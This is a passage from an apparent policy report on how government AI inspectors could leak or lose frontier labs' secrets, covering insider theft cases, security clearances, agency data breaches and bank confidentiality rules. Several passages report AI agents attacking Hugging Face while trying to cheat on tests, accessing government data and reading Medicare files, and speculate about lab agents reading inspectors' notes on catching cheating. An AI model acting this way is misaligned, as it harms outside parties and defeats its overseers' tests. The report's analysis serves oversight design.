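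In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government.

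The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, after finding that the standard range of zero to six months understated the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

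The case shows that an insider can copy valuable know-how for about a year and still have it when they leave. But labs can do more to prevent this kind of theft than any other. An inspector who could read documents only on a locked-down terminal would have struggled to take the more than 2,000 pages that prosecutors showed the jury. The badge trick shows that a lab's own records of who was in the building can be wrong.

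### The recorder at OpenAI

A second case is still an allegation. On 9 October 2026, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. The US Department of Justice announced the charge four days later in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). According to the complaint, as described in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, on 30 September OpenAI found a recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room that Alfozan had no authority to use.

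World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* reports that a grand jury indicted a former OpenAI engineer on 27 October for illegally intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial begins on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

Prosecutors have since claimed that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times. They also say he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If so, he recorded for weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

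The prosecutors also describe messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family urged Alfozan to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). But the complaint does not accuse him of spying (The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*), and prosecutors allow that he may have wanted the recordings for his own business. His lawyers say the government has produced no evidence he worked for Saudi intelligence, and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. Chhabria, who is also hearing this case, has questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge (UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi authorities*).

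OpenAI says it has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he could have learned a great deal without any of that material. Prosecutors say many of the recordings may contain trade secrets. At 150 words a minute, 160 hours of uninterrupted speech would come to about 1.4 million words, which would fill less than nine megabytes as text.

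An inspector might be invited to meetings like these and would not need a recorder to learn from them. A hidden device could also record inspectors. Prosecutors say that OpenAI executives met government officials in the same room around the time the device was there. An office where inspectors regularly discuss a lab's unsolved safety problems would be an obvious place to bug.

Alfozan also allegedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, for details of the company's meetings with Saudi officials. Anyone who gives inspectors an AI assistant should therefore check what information they can get from it about subjects outside their work.

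RAND's experts disagreed about how much physical protection a lab needs. Most of those from intelligence agencies thought measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against foreign states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the cost. The OpenAI case does little to settle the disagreement, because cheaper precautions might have been enough. A routine check found the recorder, and the room had no security camera when someone put it there.

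### Accidents

An inspector can do harm without meaning to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, citing RAND's 2024 report, say that more than 11% of reported American data breaches involved organisations disclosing information by mistake. They also found that experts thought even the weakest attackers could exploit badly configured systems and exposed passwords. A government staffer accidentally exposed access to xAI's models, and someone stole an access key from METR, which suggests that officials and outside evaluators are vulnerable too.

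An inspector's tests could also harm people outside the lab, as OpenAI's own test did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. An inspector who asked to see what a model could do with reduced safeguards would run the same risk if the test system had an unnoticed internet connection. Keeping the inspector away from the weights would not prevent this, because the model can act through its test environment while the weights stay on the lab's servers. Before the test, the lab and the inspector would both need to check that the environment was isolated.

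### Inspectors who never touch the weights

In a 2024 report, RAND urged labs to reduce the number of people who can access model weights, and most inspectors could do their work without that access. Withholding it would remove their most direct way to steal a complete model. They could still pass on training methods, the danger the RUSI taskforce called capability reconstruction.

The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is to divide a lab's insights into compartments. At level 2, a lab informally limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal lists of who may enter each compartment and a separate secrecy agreement for each. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments so that no single insider can obtain the full set of insights. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

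Level 5 would rule out the broad access that an inspector may need to follow a problem across the lab. The agency could assign a different inspector to each compartment and let a supervisor see only their conclusions. But this would bring in more insiders, and the team could miss a problem that shows up only when someone compares details from two compartments.

Choosing inspectors with less technical knowledge would not solve the problem either. An inspector who cannot follow a lab's training methods is less likely to carry them to a rival, but is also less able to tell whether those methods taught a model to deceive its users. Limiting each inspector's access to what the job requires would make more sense, so that a machine-learning expert who studies the training never sees the security team's list of unfixed flaws. That list falls outside both of RAND's definitions of what to protect,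 although a single page of it could help a foreign state's hackers steal the weights.

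## Whether vetting and security clearances stop bad insiders

Vetting is meant to avoid appointing a dishonest inspector, while limits on access reduce what one could steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list government-standard vetting only at the two highest of their five security levels. An inspector with a top-secret clearance would therefore probably have passed stricter checks than most of the lab's own staff.

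### How a top-secret clearance works

A security clearance means the government has decided it can trust a person with classified information. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the application. The applicant first completes a questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, which runs to more than 100 pages. It is a crime to lie on the questionnaire, which asks about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental-health conditions.

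Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the answers against court, credit and employment records. They also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours.

An adjudicator then weighs the results against 13 guidelines. These cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. A single problem, such as an old debt, does not necessarily disqualify an applicant. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent the problem was and whether the applicant was honest about it, but must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

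The clearance guidelines address the risk of foreign espionage much better than the risk that an inspector will help a competitor. For example, an adjudicator would worry about a large investment in a foreign company but probably not about shares in a rival American lab.

People with top-secret clearances used to go through a new investigation about every five years. Continuous vetting has largely replaced this, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Automated checks now search records for signs of trouble, such as an arrest, and alert security staff. But someone still has to look into each alert, and pending cases from these alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that contractors complain nobody can tell them when open cases will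 end. Some people with open cases are still working in trusted positions.

Clearances also take a long time. For contractors, ClearanceJobs gives an average of 243 days for a first top-secret clearance (20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision). The government's target is 75 days, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026). The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review* (2026) gives a figure of 205 days across the whole government, but this leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out, includes a great many military recruits. Inspectors would be civilian officials, so neither figure fits exactly, but a new inspectorate would probably wait more than six months for its first cleared recruits.

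One way to avoid the wait for a final vetting decision is to let inspectors start work before it is made. About 80% of people going through government vetting of all kinds start early like this, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter. An inspector who did so would enter the lab after little more than a form showing no problems, a fingerprint check and a few records searches.

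The agency could instead hire people who already have clearances. The Defense Department can accept a vetted person from another part of the department in about two days. But hiring this way would favour recruits from the armed forces and intelligence agencies, who may know less about machine learning and whom the labs may trust less.

### Being cleared and needing to know

A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets but does not entitle them to see any particular secret. Under Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, a person must also sign a secrecy agreement and have a need to know, meaning their official work requires that specific information. For example, an inspector with a top-secret clearance who checks a lab's cybersecurity tests has no right to read the Navy's submarine plans.

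The same principle could limit what each inspector sees inside a lab. Congress or the agency would have to create that rule, because the executive order doesn't cover a company's private files. They would also have to choose who decides what an inspector needs to know. A lab could use that power to hide its problems, and the rule would do little to restrain inspectors who applied it themselves. An agency security officer outside the inspection team might be a better choice.

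### Why a lab's secrets are usually not classified

Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produces it, or has someone else produce it. Control means that an agency has the authority to regulate access. The information must also fall into one of several listed categories, and its release must threaten national security. Model weights that a company trains with its own money normally don't meet the ownership and control requirement, however dangerous they are. Showing them to an inspector probably wouldn't change that, but a contract to build a model for the Pentagon might.

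The government produces an inspector's report, so officials could classify it, for example if it described a security weakness at a lab whose models the military uses. The lab's own notes on that weakness would stay unclassified, and the engineers who had to fix the weakness might lack the clearance to read the report.

The distinction affects which laws apply to a leak. An official who reveals the classified report risks prosecution under laws on national-security secrets, while one who reveals the lab's own file would mainly face laws on trade secrets and confidential business information, some of which carry much lighter penalties.

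How long an inspector must stay silent also depends on whether the information is classified. Everyone with access to classified information signs an agreement that binds them for life, unless the government releases them from it. But the agreement covers only classified information, so it wouldn't stop a retired inspector from revealing a lab's unclassified training method. The agency should therefore require a separate agreement that covers company secrets and continues after the inspector leaves.

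The Atomic Energy Act is one of two laws that can impose secrecy on information that private people create. It restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a temporary court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Act might also cover a model's detailed answers about bomb design, which would give inspectors and lab staff strict duties for one small part of a lab's work.

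The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security, even when the inventor is a private company. The government has thousands of these secrecy orders in force. However, the Act applies only when someone seeks a patent, so it does not cover training methods that labs keep as trade secrets.

### Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira

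Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance when he copied a huge number of documents from the National Security Agency, where he worked as a contractor, and gave them to journalists in 2013. As a systems administrator, he could access far more than he needed to know. Prosecutors charged him with theft and with violating the Espionage Act.

Snowden says he leaked secrets to expose unlawful surveillance. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that one programme he had revealed, the mass collection of Americans' phone records, was illegal. Vetting is poorly suited to predicting such leaks, because someone with no debts or foreign ties can decide years after being cleared that the public ought to know a secret. An inspector who believed that a lab and the government were both hiding a dangerous model might make the same decision.

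Teixeira's motives were less political. He was a young airman who maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard and held a top-secret clearance. From 2022 he shared classified documents, including reports on the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on Discord, a chat platform. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

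There had been warnings about Teixeira. His high school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about guns and petrol bombs. In September 2022 his superiors caught him taking notes on classified intelligence, and the next month they told him to stop exploring material he did not need. Early in 2023 someone saw him exploring such material again. An Air Force investigation later found that some members of his unit had known of suspicious behaviour and failed to report it fully.

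So the Air Force's main failure came after it had given Teixeira access. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* points out that the US government mostly handles personnel vetting and insider threats through separate policies and offices, which may make it harder to connect such warnings. An AI inspectorate would have a further problem, because supervisors might work in Washington and rarely see their inspectors. The lab's employees would be the first to notice an inspector's odd behaviour, but might hesitate to report the official inspecting them.

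### John Rogers at the Federal Reserve

Of the three men, Rogers had the job most like an inspector's. He advised the Federal Reserve on international finance and had access to confidential information that could move markets. In January 2025 prosecutors accused him of conspiring to steal trade secrets for China.

According to the Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison*, Rogers met a Chinese intelligence operative at a conference in China and began a secret relationship with him in 2017. He removed markings from restricted documents and emailed them to his personal account. He printed others to take to China, where he passed on information in hotel rooms while pretending to teach classes. He also got work at Chinese universities. The Justice Department's *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal Reserve Indicted on Charges of Economic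 Espionage* says one of them paid him about $450,000 in 2023.

Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the jury acquitted Rogers of the main charge, conspiring to steal the information. The jury convicted him only of lying to investigators. He had told them in 2020 that he had "never" shared restricted information outside the Federal Reserve. In July Judge Dabney Friedrich sentenced him to 38 months in prison.

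Neither Justice Department announcement mentions a security clearance, so the case is a weak test of whether clearances work. If the government's account is right, though, the case shows why checks at hiring are not enough. Rogers had spent decades at the Federal Reserve, and the relationship began late in his career. Automated searches of American records might also have missed hotel meetings in China. Requiring staff to report foreign contacts and get the agency's approval for outside jobs would help only if someone checked what they reported.

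### American spying through UN inspectors in Iraq

Vetting offers no protection when the inspector's own government wants the secrets. In 1991 the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid material from the inspectors, who began listening to the radio and phone traffic of the security units that moved it. At first they carried scanners in backpacks, according to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999). In March 1998 American military intelligence agents entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and planted devices that sent recordings to the National Security Agency.

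In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed listening equipment in Iraq, and said UNSCOM had asked for it. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts of the recordings that concerned weapons and kept the rest. Officials admitted to TIME that the recordings could help them track Saddam Hussein's security team and find bombing targets, though they described the help as modest.

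In March, The Washington Post reported a more serious allegation, that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. Springer writes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the operation had nothing to do with banned weapons and that, according to the Post, the commission did not know about it. UNSCOM's current and former heads denied any knowledge of it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM.

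These revelations made it harder to send UNSCOM back to Iraq, though they did not drive the inspectors out. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, said in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and in December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. The spying was probably only part of the reason, because China, France and Russia had wanted a less confrontational body anyway. UN weapons inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

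The changes that followed mainly concerned whom inspectors worked for. Governments had supplied most of UNSCOM's staff and kept paying them, so inspectors could be accused of putting their own countries first, as the Mail & Guardian explains. A panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible and that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors (Amorim (1999), in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, adopted the one-way rule and told Arms Control Today in *Anticipating Inspections* that he would throw out anyone he found working for another agency.

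An AI inspectorate could not adopt all of this, since its staff would be government employees. But Congress could forbid them to hold a second post with an intelligence agency or collect information for one. A background check would not replace such a ban, because an inspector who secretly copied a lab's files for the National Security Agency might have a clean record and believe they were serving their country.

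### How often cleared people betray secrets

Famous cases show that vetted people sometimes betray their employers, but not how often. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) describes a Defense Department research centre's files on 173 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2007, or just under three a year. If three million people held clearances in a typical year (a rough guess) and all 173 were among them, the rate would be about one known spy per million cleared people per year. Taylor and Snow (2010) estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason.

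These figures almost certainly understate the risk from inspectors. They leave out spies nobody caught, and Herbig's count stops before Snowden and Teixeira. An inspector at a leading AI lab would also be a much more attractive target than the average clearance holder, because the inspector would see things every week that foreign governments badly want. About 3.7 million people had clearances in 2023, according to *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026), and many of them rarely handle anything that sensitive.

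*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) uses a broader definition and gives a much larger count of 1,485 spies who targeted the US government or private organisations on American soil between 1990 and 2019, about 50 a year. This count includes spying on companies, which is closer to what an AI lab faces, but it can't be used to calculate a rate for cleared officials because it also includes other people.

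The risk depends heavily on the missing number. Suppose 50 inspectors work for ten years. At one spy per million people per year, the chance that at least one of them spies is about one in 2,000. If each inspector instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spying each year, it is 39%. Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* reports a similar point from Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, who says that insider threats in general are unlikely on any given day but likely to happen eventually.

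Even a reliable rate would not show how well vetting works. Measuring that would require comparing vetted people with similar people who had not been vetted, or at least counting the would-be spies whom vetting had turned away or deterred. A study by PERSEREC (2019), the same Defense Department research centre, is more relevant to company secrets because it covered the deliberate removal of the department's resources regardless of classification. But it was designed to find warning signs that came before arrests, and because it studied people who were caught, it cannot provide the comparison.

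About three-quarters of the Americans with security clearances who were arrested for espionage over one 20-year period either offered their services to a foreign power or joined a close friend who had done so, according to Heuer, a Defense Department security researcher. The finding is old, and it may overstate the share of spies who volunteer, since they may be easier to catch. Still, it suggests that an inspection agency should worry about inspectors who become angry, indebted or disillusioned on the job, as well as about foreign recruiters.

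### Moving between labs and government

A more ordinary risk is that an inspector sympathizes with another lab. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so an inspectorate would probably have to recruit from those companies, even though suspicion of industry ties reportedly led to Collin Burns losing his job at CAISI.

Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, with exceptions for small holdings. Ethics rules generally bar new officials from specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. A recruit from OpenAI would therefore normally have to wait before inspecting OpenAI. But the recruit might inspect Anthropic straight away and learn things that would interest former colleagues. Selling OpenAI shares would remove the recruit's financial motive to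 help those colleagues, but the friendships would remain.

A senior bank examiner who was responsible for a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in the job may not take paid work there for one year after leaving the agency. Congress passed this rule in 2004, after a Senate investigation found that the lead examiner at Riggs Bank had gone to work for the bank. The rule is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a bank in the hope of a job. An examiner who breaks it can face a fine and a ban from the industry.

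The banking rule would do little to protect a lab's secrets, because it covers only the institution that the examiner oversaw. Under such a rule, an inspector who had overseen Anthropic could immediately take a job at OpenAI. A rule for AI labs would also need to cover competitors, at least for inspectors who had seen unpublished training methods.

Such a ban would be stricter than anything most lab employees face. California, where several leading labs are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, so a lab's own engineers can usually do what the ban would forbid. If the ban deterred the few experts who could do the job, the government would have weaker inspectors, and departing engineers would still take the same methods with them. Paying former inspectors during the waiting period would make the ban easier to accept and would probably cost little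 for a staff of a few dozen.

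## Whether agencies can protect what inspectors bring back

Even an honest inspector has to report back to the agency. Notes, drafts and emails then sit on the agency's computers, where the lab can no longer protect them. Hackers have broken into several federal agencies that hold companies' secrets. In the case closest to AI inspection, hackers could read bank supervisors' email for almost two years.

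### The bank regulator's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks. In May 2023 hackers got into its email through an administrator's account, and they kept their access for about 21 months. They could read about 103 mailboxes, including those of senior deputy comptrollers, and roughly 150,000 emails, according to *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025). The OCC learned of the breach only when Microsoft's security team noticed unusual activity and alerted the agency on 11 February 2025. The OCC cut off the access the next day. Two months later it was still unclear who was responsible.

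At first the OCC described the breach as minor. Its public notice of 26 February said that a "limited number" of accounts were involved and that there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector. On 8 April the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which it used in examinations. The OCC gives banks 36 hours to report serious incidents of their own, but some banks learned how serious this breach was only from press reports in April, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025).

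Banks also regularly send the OCC descriptions of their cyber defences and assessments of their weak points. As of mid-April, the agency had not told the banks whether the hackers had obtained any of these. An inspector's email about an unfixed flaw at an AI lab would be just as useful to an attacker.

JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by halting electronic sharing with the OCC. Banking Dive, citing The Wall Street Journal, lists Bank of America among the banks that paused, but The Paypers reports that it sent information through channels it considered safer. Citigroup changed nothing, and a source told Banking Dive that it had not routinely emailed classified information. But Citigroup was also under an OCC order that tightened its oversight, so it may have felt less free to refuse.

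The OCC's on-site examiners kept their access to bank information throughout. This is an argument for resident inspectors, who could keep reading records at a lab even if it no longer trusted their agency's network.

The OCC said that the compromised account existed only in the cloud and that it had no evidence that other cloud accounts were compromised, according to RegReport's *OCC contends February security breach was limited in scope* (2025). This is little comfort to the banks, because that one administrator's account was enough to open about 103 mailboxes.

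The agency reset every login and hired outside investigators. By June 2026 it was using three security firms and had begun to bring its own controls closer to those it expects of banks, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). The report also notes that auditors rated the agency's security programme Level 4, the second-highest of five levels, for fiscal year 2025. Microsoft found the hackers that same year, so a good audit rating is weak evidence that an agency's email is safe.

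### Chemical plants' security plans

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps other federal agencies defend their networks. It also ran an online tool through which chemical plants submitted their security plans and vulnerability assessments. On 23 January 2024, an intruder broke into an Ivanti remote-access device connected to the tool. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product.

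The intruder installed a webshell, a small program for running commands on the device, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January and took the system offline. In a letter to the companies, CISA (2024) said it had found no evidence that the intruder had stolen data or got beyond the device. The plants' files were encrypted and the intruder could not reach the keys, so encryption probably prevented a much worse breach. An AI inspectorate could protect its files in the same way.

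CISA sent that letter on 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion. A plant whose plans had been stolen would have spent those months relying on defences an attacker had already studied.

CISA should perhaps have deleted some of these files by then. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Top-Screen Tips* records that Congress let the agency's power to inspect the plants expire on 28 July 2023. Six months later, CISA was apparently still storing what the plants had submitted since 2007. A law creating AI inspectors should require their agency to delete a lab's records when it no longer needs them.

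### Clearance files

The Office of Personnel Management used to run most background checks for security clearances. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million, according to SecurityWeek (2016). Investigators suspected attackers based in China.

The hackers had taken the clearance files in July and August 2014. They got in with a login belonging to KeyPoint, a background-check contractor. OPM had expelled another intruder in May 2014 and did not realise that a second was still inside, Dark Reading reports. The agency kept such poor logs that nobody will ever know everything the hackers took, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

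OPM's director resigned in July 2015, and the government eventually moved background checks to the Defense Department. But it can't retrieve the stolen files, and the personal details in them would help a spy agency choose whom to bribe or blackmail. Vetting AI inspectors, which is meant to keep spies out of the labs, would create similar files on them. If hackers stole those files, the theft would help foreign spy agencies recruit inspectors who had been cleared.

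### Unpublished earnings

Companies file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through a system called EDGAR. They can send a test filing first to check that the system will accept it, and some put their real, unpublished earnings in the test. In 2016 a hacker exploited a software flaw in this part of the system, bypassed the login and copied test filings. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders used them to buy and sell shares before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016, making at least $4.1 million.

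The SEC found the intrusion in 2016 and fixed the flaw, but realised only in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the information, according to FIA's *SEC hacked* (2017). The SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, who had taken office in May, first heard about the intrusion that August. Clayton now leads the Super Intelligence Force. The SEC told the public in September, hired more security staff and planned to ask Congress for money to modernise its systems. Its inspector general later made 14 recommendations.

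Checking whether a form would load did not require real earnings. Inspectors could avoid the same mistake by leaving launch dates and unreleased test results out of any report that does not depend on them, since traders might pay for that information too.

### Officials with permission to look

Encryption and better passwords do not help when the agency gives someone access to the files. This was a concern in February 2025, when staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) arrived at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises banks, lenders and some payment companies. According to a lawsuit by its staff union, the bureau's acting director told employees to give the DOGE team access to all unclassified systems.

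Elon Musk was then directing DOGE's work. Less than two weeks earlier, his social network X had announced a payments service with Visa. The CFPB held confidential information about companies with competing services, including PayPal and Block, the owner of Cash App. Democrats in Congress objected that Musk could learn his rivals' secrets. The White House replied that he would step aside from any work that posed a conflict of interest.

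There is no public evidence that the files reached Musk or his companies. The litigation that followed mostly concerned employees' records and the administration's attempt to shrink the bureau, so it did not establish what DOGE staff had read about particular firms. The bureau's own safeguards were also poor. In May 2025 its inspector general found that the bureau's rules did not properly limit who could open confidential supervisory information, and that it had no set process for telling companies about a breach (SIFMA, *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)*, 2025).

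This dispute is relevant to AI labs because Musk also controlled xAI, a competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic. If someone with a stake in one lab gained authority over the inspectorate, they might be able to read the other labs' files without breaching security.

Congress could bar anyone with a financial interest in a competitor from opening a lab's records. It could also require someone the agency's head cannot dismiss to keep a log of who opens them, and let the lab see the entries about its own records. An administration determined to ignore these rules could still do so, but the lab could use the log as evidence in court.

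### Breaches at labs and AI testers

Labs have also had security failures. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had left a database containing more than a million log entries, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet.

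Insiders have also caused trouble, as Linwei Ding did at Google. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who conclude from the alleged bugging at OpenAI that AI companies should control employees' access more tightly.

These cases do not show whether labs or agencies are safer. Federal agencies must report major incidents to Congress, while labs have often been free not to disclose theirs, so the agencies' record may look worse than it is. The agencies above have also had decades longer to accumulate incidents.

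A second copy adds risk even when the agency is as secure as the lab. For example, if each had an independent 10% chance per year of losing a document to hackers, the chance of a leak would rise from 10% with only the lab's copy to 19% with both. These figures are invented for illustration, but the agency would have to be much more secure than the lab for its copy to add little risk.

The theft of METR's access key shows that attackers are interested in people who test AI, but METR is a nonprofit, so the theft is weak evidence about government testers.

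AI models are a newer threat to agencies. In September 2026, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the SEC and tried to hack an Education Department website. The agents may not have reached anything confidential at the Census Bureau or the SEC, since both publish a great deal of data. In the Medicare breach, though, OpenAI's model did read internal files.

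An AI inspectorate might attract such agents more than most government offices do, because any test questions and grading notes it stored would give an agent what it needs to cheat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat.

### Keeping the records at the lab

One way to stop hackers from stealing inspection records from an agency is to store them elsewhere. Four financial trade groups proposed this after the OCC breach, in a June 2025 letter to the Treasury published by SIFMA. They want regulators to stop collecting sensitive data by email and web portal and to delete what they already hold. Examiners would read the material at the firm, or on the firm's computers with limits on downloading, copying and printing. A lab could do this with the locked-down terminals proposed for controlled access.

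Such a rule would have reduced the damage in most of the cases above. The OCC's hackers would have found fewer documents about banks' weaknesses, and CISA would not have had a central collection of chemical plants' security plans to lose. It would also slow down officials who misuse their authority. A team that took over the inspectorate would have to ask each lab for its records, which would give the lab time to challenge the request.

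The trade groups have an interest in showing regulators less. They also want firms to be able to redact open vulnerabilities and details of weak controls, which a security inspector most needs to see. A lab could keep the records on its premises without the right to redact them.

The greatest drawback is that the lab would be storing the evidence against itself. A cryptographic hash would expose tampering but could not restore the original file. It might be better to keep the files on an encrypted server in a locked room at the lab, with only the agency holding the keys. The lab could not read the files, and hackers who stole the keys from the agency would still need to get the files. The lab could still destroy the server, so the agency might want to keep a second encrypted copy with a court or another independent custodian.

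Records kept at the lab would also be exposed to spies and hackers who have gotten into the lab, and to the lab's own AI agents. An agent that can search the company's network might find an inspector's notes on how to catch such agents cheating, unless the inspector's server is on a separate network.

Federal law generally requires agencies to preserve records of their official business. Congress would need to clarify how this requirement applies to files stored at a company, and guarantee the agency's inspector general access to them. Otherwise, a lab and a friendly agency could keep an embarrassing file at the company, where nobody else is allowed to see it.

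Keeping inspectors' notes at each lab would also make it harder to notice the same fault at several labs. Someone would have to compare the notes, and no lab would want to hold notes about its rivals. The agency could keep short descriptions of each fault without the technical evidence, but they might be too vague to show that two labs have the same problem.

Some information has to leave the lab under any rule. OpenAI could not have warned Australia about the Medicare portal without describing the flaw to someone outside the company. Suppose an inspectorate has 50 inspectors who each send headquarters two short findings a month. Over 21 months, the time hackers spent in the OCC's email, they would send 2,100 findings, compared with the roughly 150,000 emails those hackers could read. An intruder would have far less to read, but a larger share of it would describe a serious problem.

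The agency would therefore still need good security for those findings, and a duty to tell the lab quickly if anyone stole them, so that the lab could hurry to fix the flaws they describe. The trade groups want regulators to notify firms within 72 hours of a breach. The law currently requires only that agencies do so without unreasonable delay. Two months after Microsoft's warning, the OCC was still working out which banks' information the hackers had seen.

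## How banking's confidentiality rules would work at an AI lab

An AI inspectorate would need secure storage for its records and rules about who its staff and the labs may share inspection information with. The most detailed American rules of this kind come from bank supervision. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, each have their own.

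### What banks have to keep secret

Under the Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, confidential supervisory information (CSI) includes anything the Federal Reserve creates or obtains in supervising or investigating a bank, and anything derived from that. Examination reports and letters between examiners and the bank are both CSI. If a manager quotes one sentence of a report in an email, that part of the email is also CSI.

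A bank's own business records are not confidential supervisory information (CSI) while they stay in the bank's files, unless they contain supervisory material. When an examiner takes a copy, the copy becomes CSI. In explaining a rule it proposed in August, the OCC (2026) gives the example of a business plan that would be CSI in the regulator's files but an ordinary company document on the bank's computer.

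Confidential supervisory information remains the Federal Reserve's property even when a bank holds it. Nobody may disclose it without written permission from the Fed's General Counsel, unless the rule makes an exception. Fed ownership stops a bank from publishing its good results and hiding the bad ones, and gives the Fed a claim on documents that leak. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency says secrecy helps keep examiners and banks candid with each other and helps avoid bank runs.

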